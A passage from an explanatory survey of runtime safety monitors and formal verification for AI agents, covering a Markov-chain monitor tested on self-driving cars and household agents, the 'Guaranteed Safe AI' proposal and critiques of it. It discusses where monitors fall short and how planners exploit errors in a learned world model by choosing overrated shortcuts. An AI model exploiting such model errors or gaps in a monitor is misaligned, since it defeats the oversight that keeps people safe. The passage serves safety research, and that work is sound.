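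Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on self-driving cars and household agents. For the cars, it warned of collisions and traffic violations up to 15.8 seconds in advance at a threshold that caused no false alarms, and up to 38.7 seconds at stricter thresholds. Typical warnings may come much later. In the household tasks, prompting the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it had completed without a monitor. Stopping the agent at the strictest setting reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed even fewer tasks. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds for the household agents and about 100 milliseconds for the cars.

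The results show that even a crude chain can give useful warnings, but its exact probabilities are harder to trust. The chain assumes that the next abstract state depends only on the current one, while a language model may act on an instruction it received twenty steps earlier. Wang and colleagues give a PAC analysis of how many traces the chain needs, but only under standard assumptions about how the traces are generated. A new version of the language model or a different kind of task would require new traces. The chain also describes how the agent acts without a monitor, and the monitor's interventions change that behaviour.

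### Can a world model support a safety guarantee?

Some researchers want to build much more ambitious guarantees on models of this kind. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose that a powerful AI system should come with a world model, a specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, the specification states which effects are acceptable, and the verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. In a small instance of this scheme, the world model is an MDP, the specification is an upper limit on the Pmax of failure, and the verifier is a model checker that returns certificates. The British research agency ARIA began funding work on the proposal in 2024.

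Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that such a proof is about the model, not the world. For instance, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require modeling its effects in a human body, which nobody can do in enough detail. Nobody could measure the initial state of the world precisely enough either.

Supporters reply that an imprecise model is enough if it includes everything the real system might do. Where knowledge is missing, the model can use intervals or leave choices open. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens, and switch to a simple safe controller when they differ.

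The experiments on perception give both sides some support. Cleaveland and colleagues' intervals contained the true risk of a crash in a realistic simulator, with a detector that nobody had modelled in detail. But the car faced a single obstacle, and the only uncertain quantity was the detection rate at each distance. Including everything that might happen also widens the bounds, as with the agent that always reached its waypoint but had a verified success rate of only 0.58. In a world model that covers people and institutions, the bounds could easily become so wide that no useful system would pass.

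A planner that maximises success in a learned model tends to choose actions whose success the model overestimates, like the warehouse robot's shortcut. More capable AI systems make this problem worse because stronger planners find more of these errors. Switching to a safe controller helps only if the disagreement shows up before the harm is done.

AI systems now produce machine-checked proofs of results such as the failure of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, so writing the proofs looks like less of an obstacle than it did in 2024. But showing that a world model is accurate still takes data, because no proof can show it, and all the limits on samples apply.

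In a paper outlining a vision for future research, Delgrange suggests including the model's reliability in the model itself. The agent would keep estimating the local error as it learns, and the verifier would reject plans that enter regions where the error is large or unknown. In an unfamiliar environment, a language model would write a small world model in PRISM's language, a model checker would look for violations, and the language model would revise its program. Delgrange notes that most existing methods for verifying agents while they learn need an accurate model or known dynamics, or do not scale to large domains.

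The working examples are still far from the proposal's goals. The TaxiNet model has 15 combinations of position and heading, and the model of the car in the valley has 1,008 combinations of position and speed. A world model for an AI system that exchanges messages with people would have to bound how those people respond.
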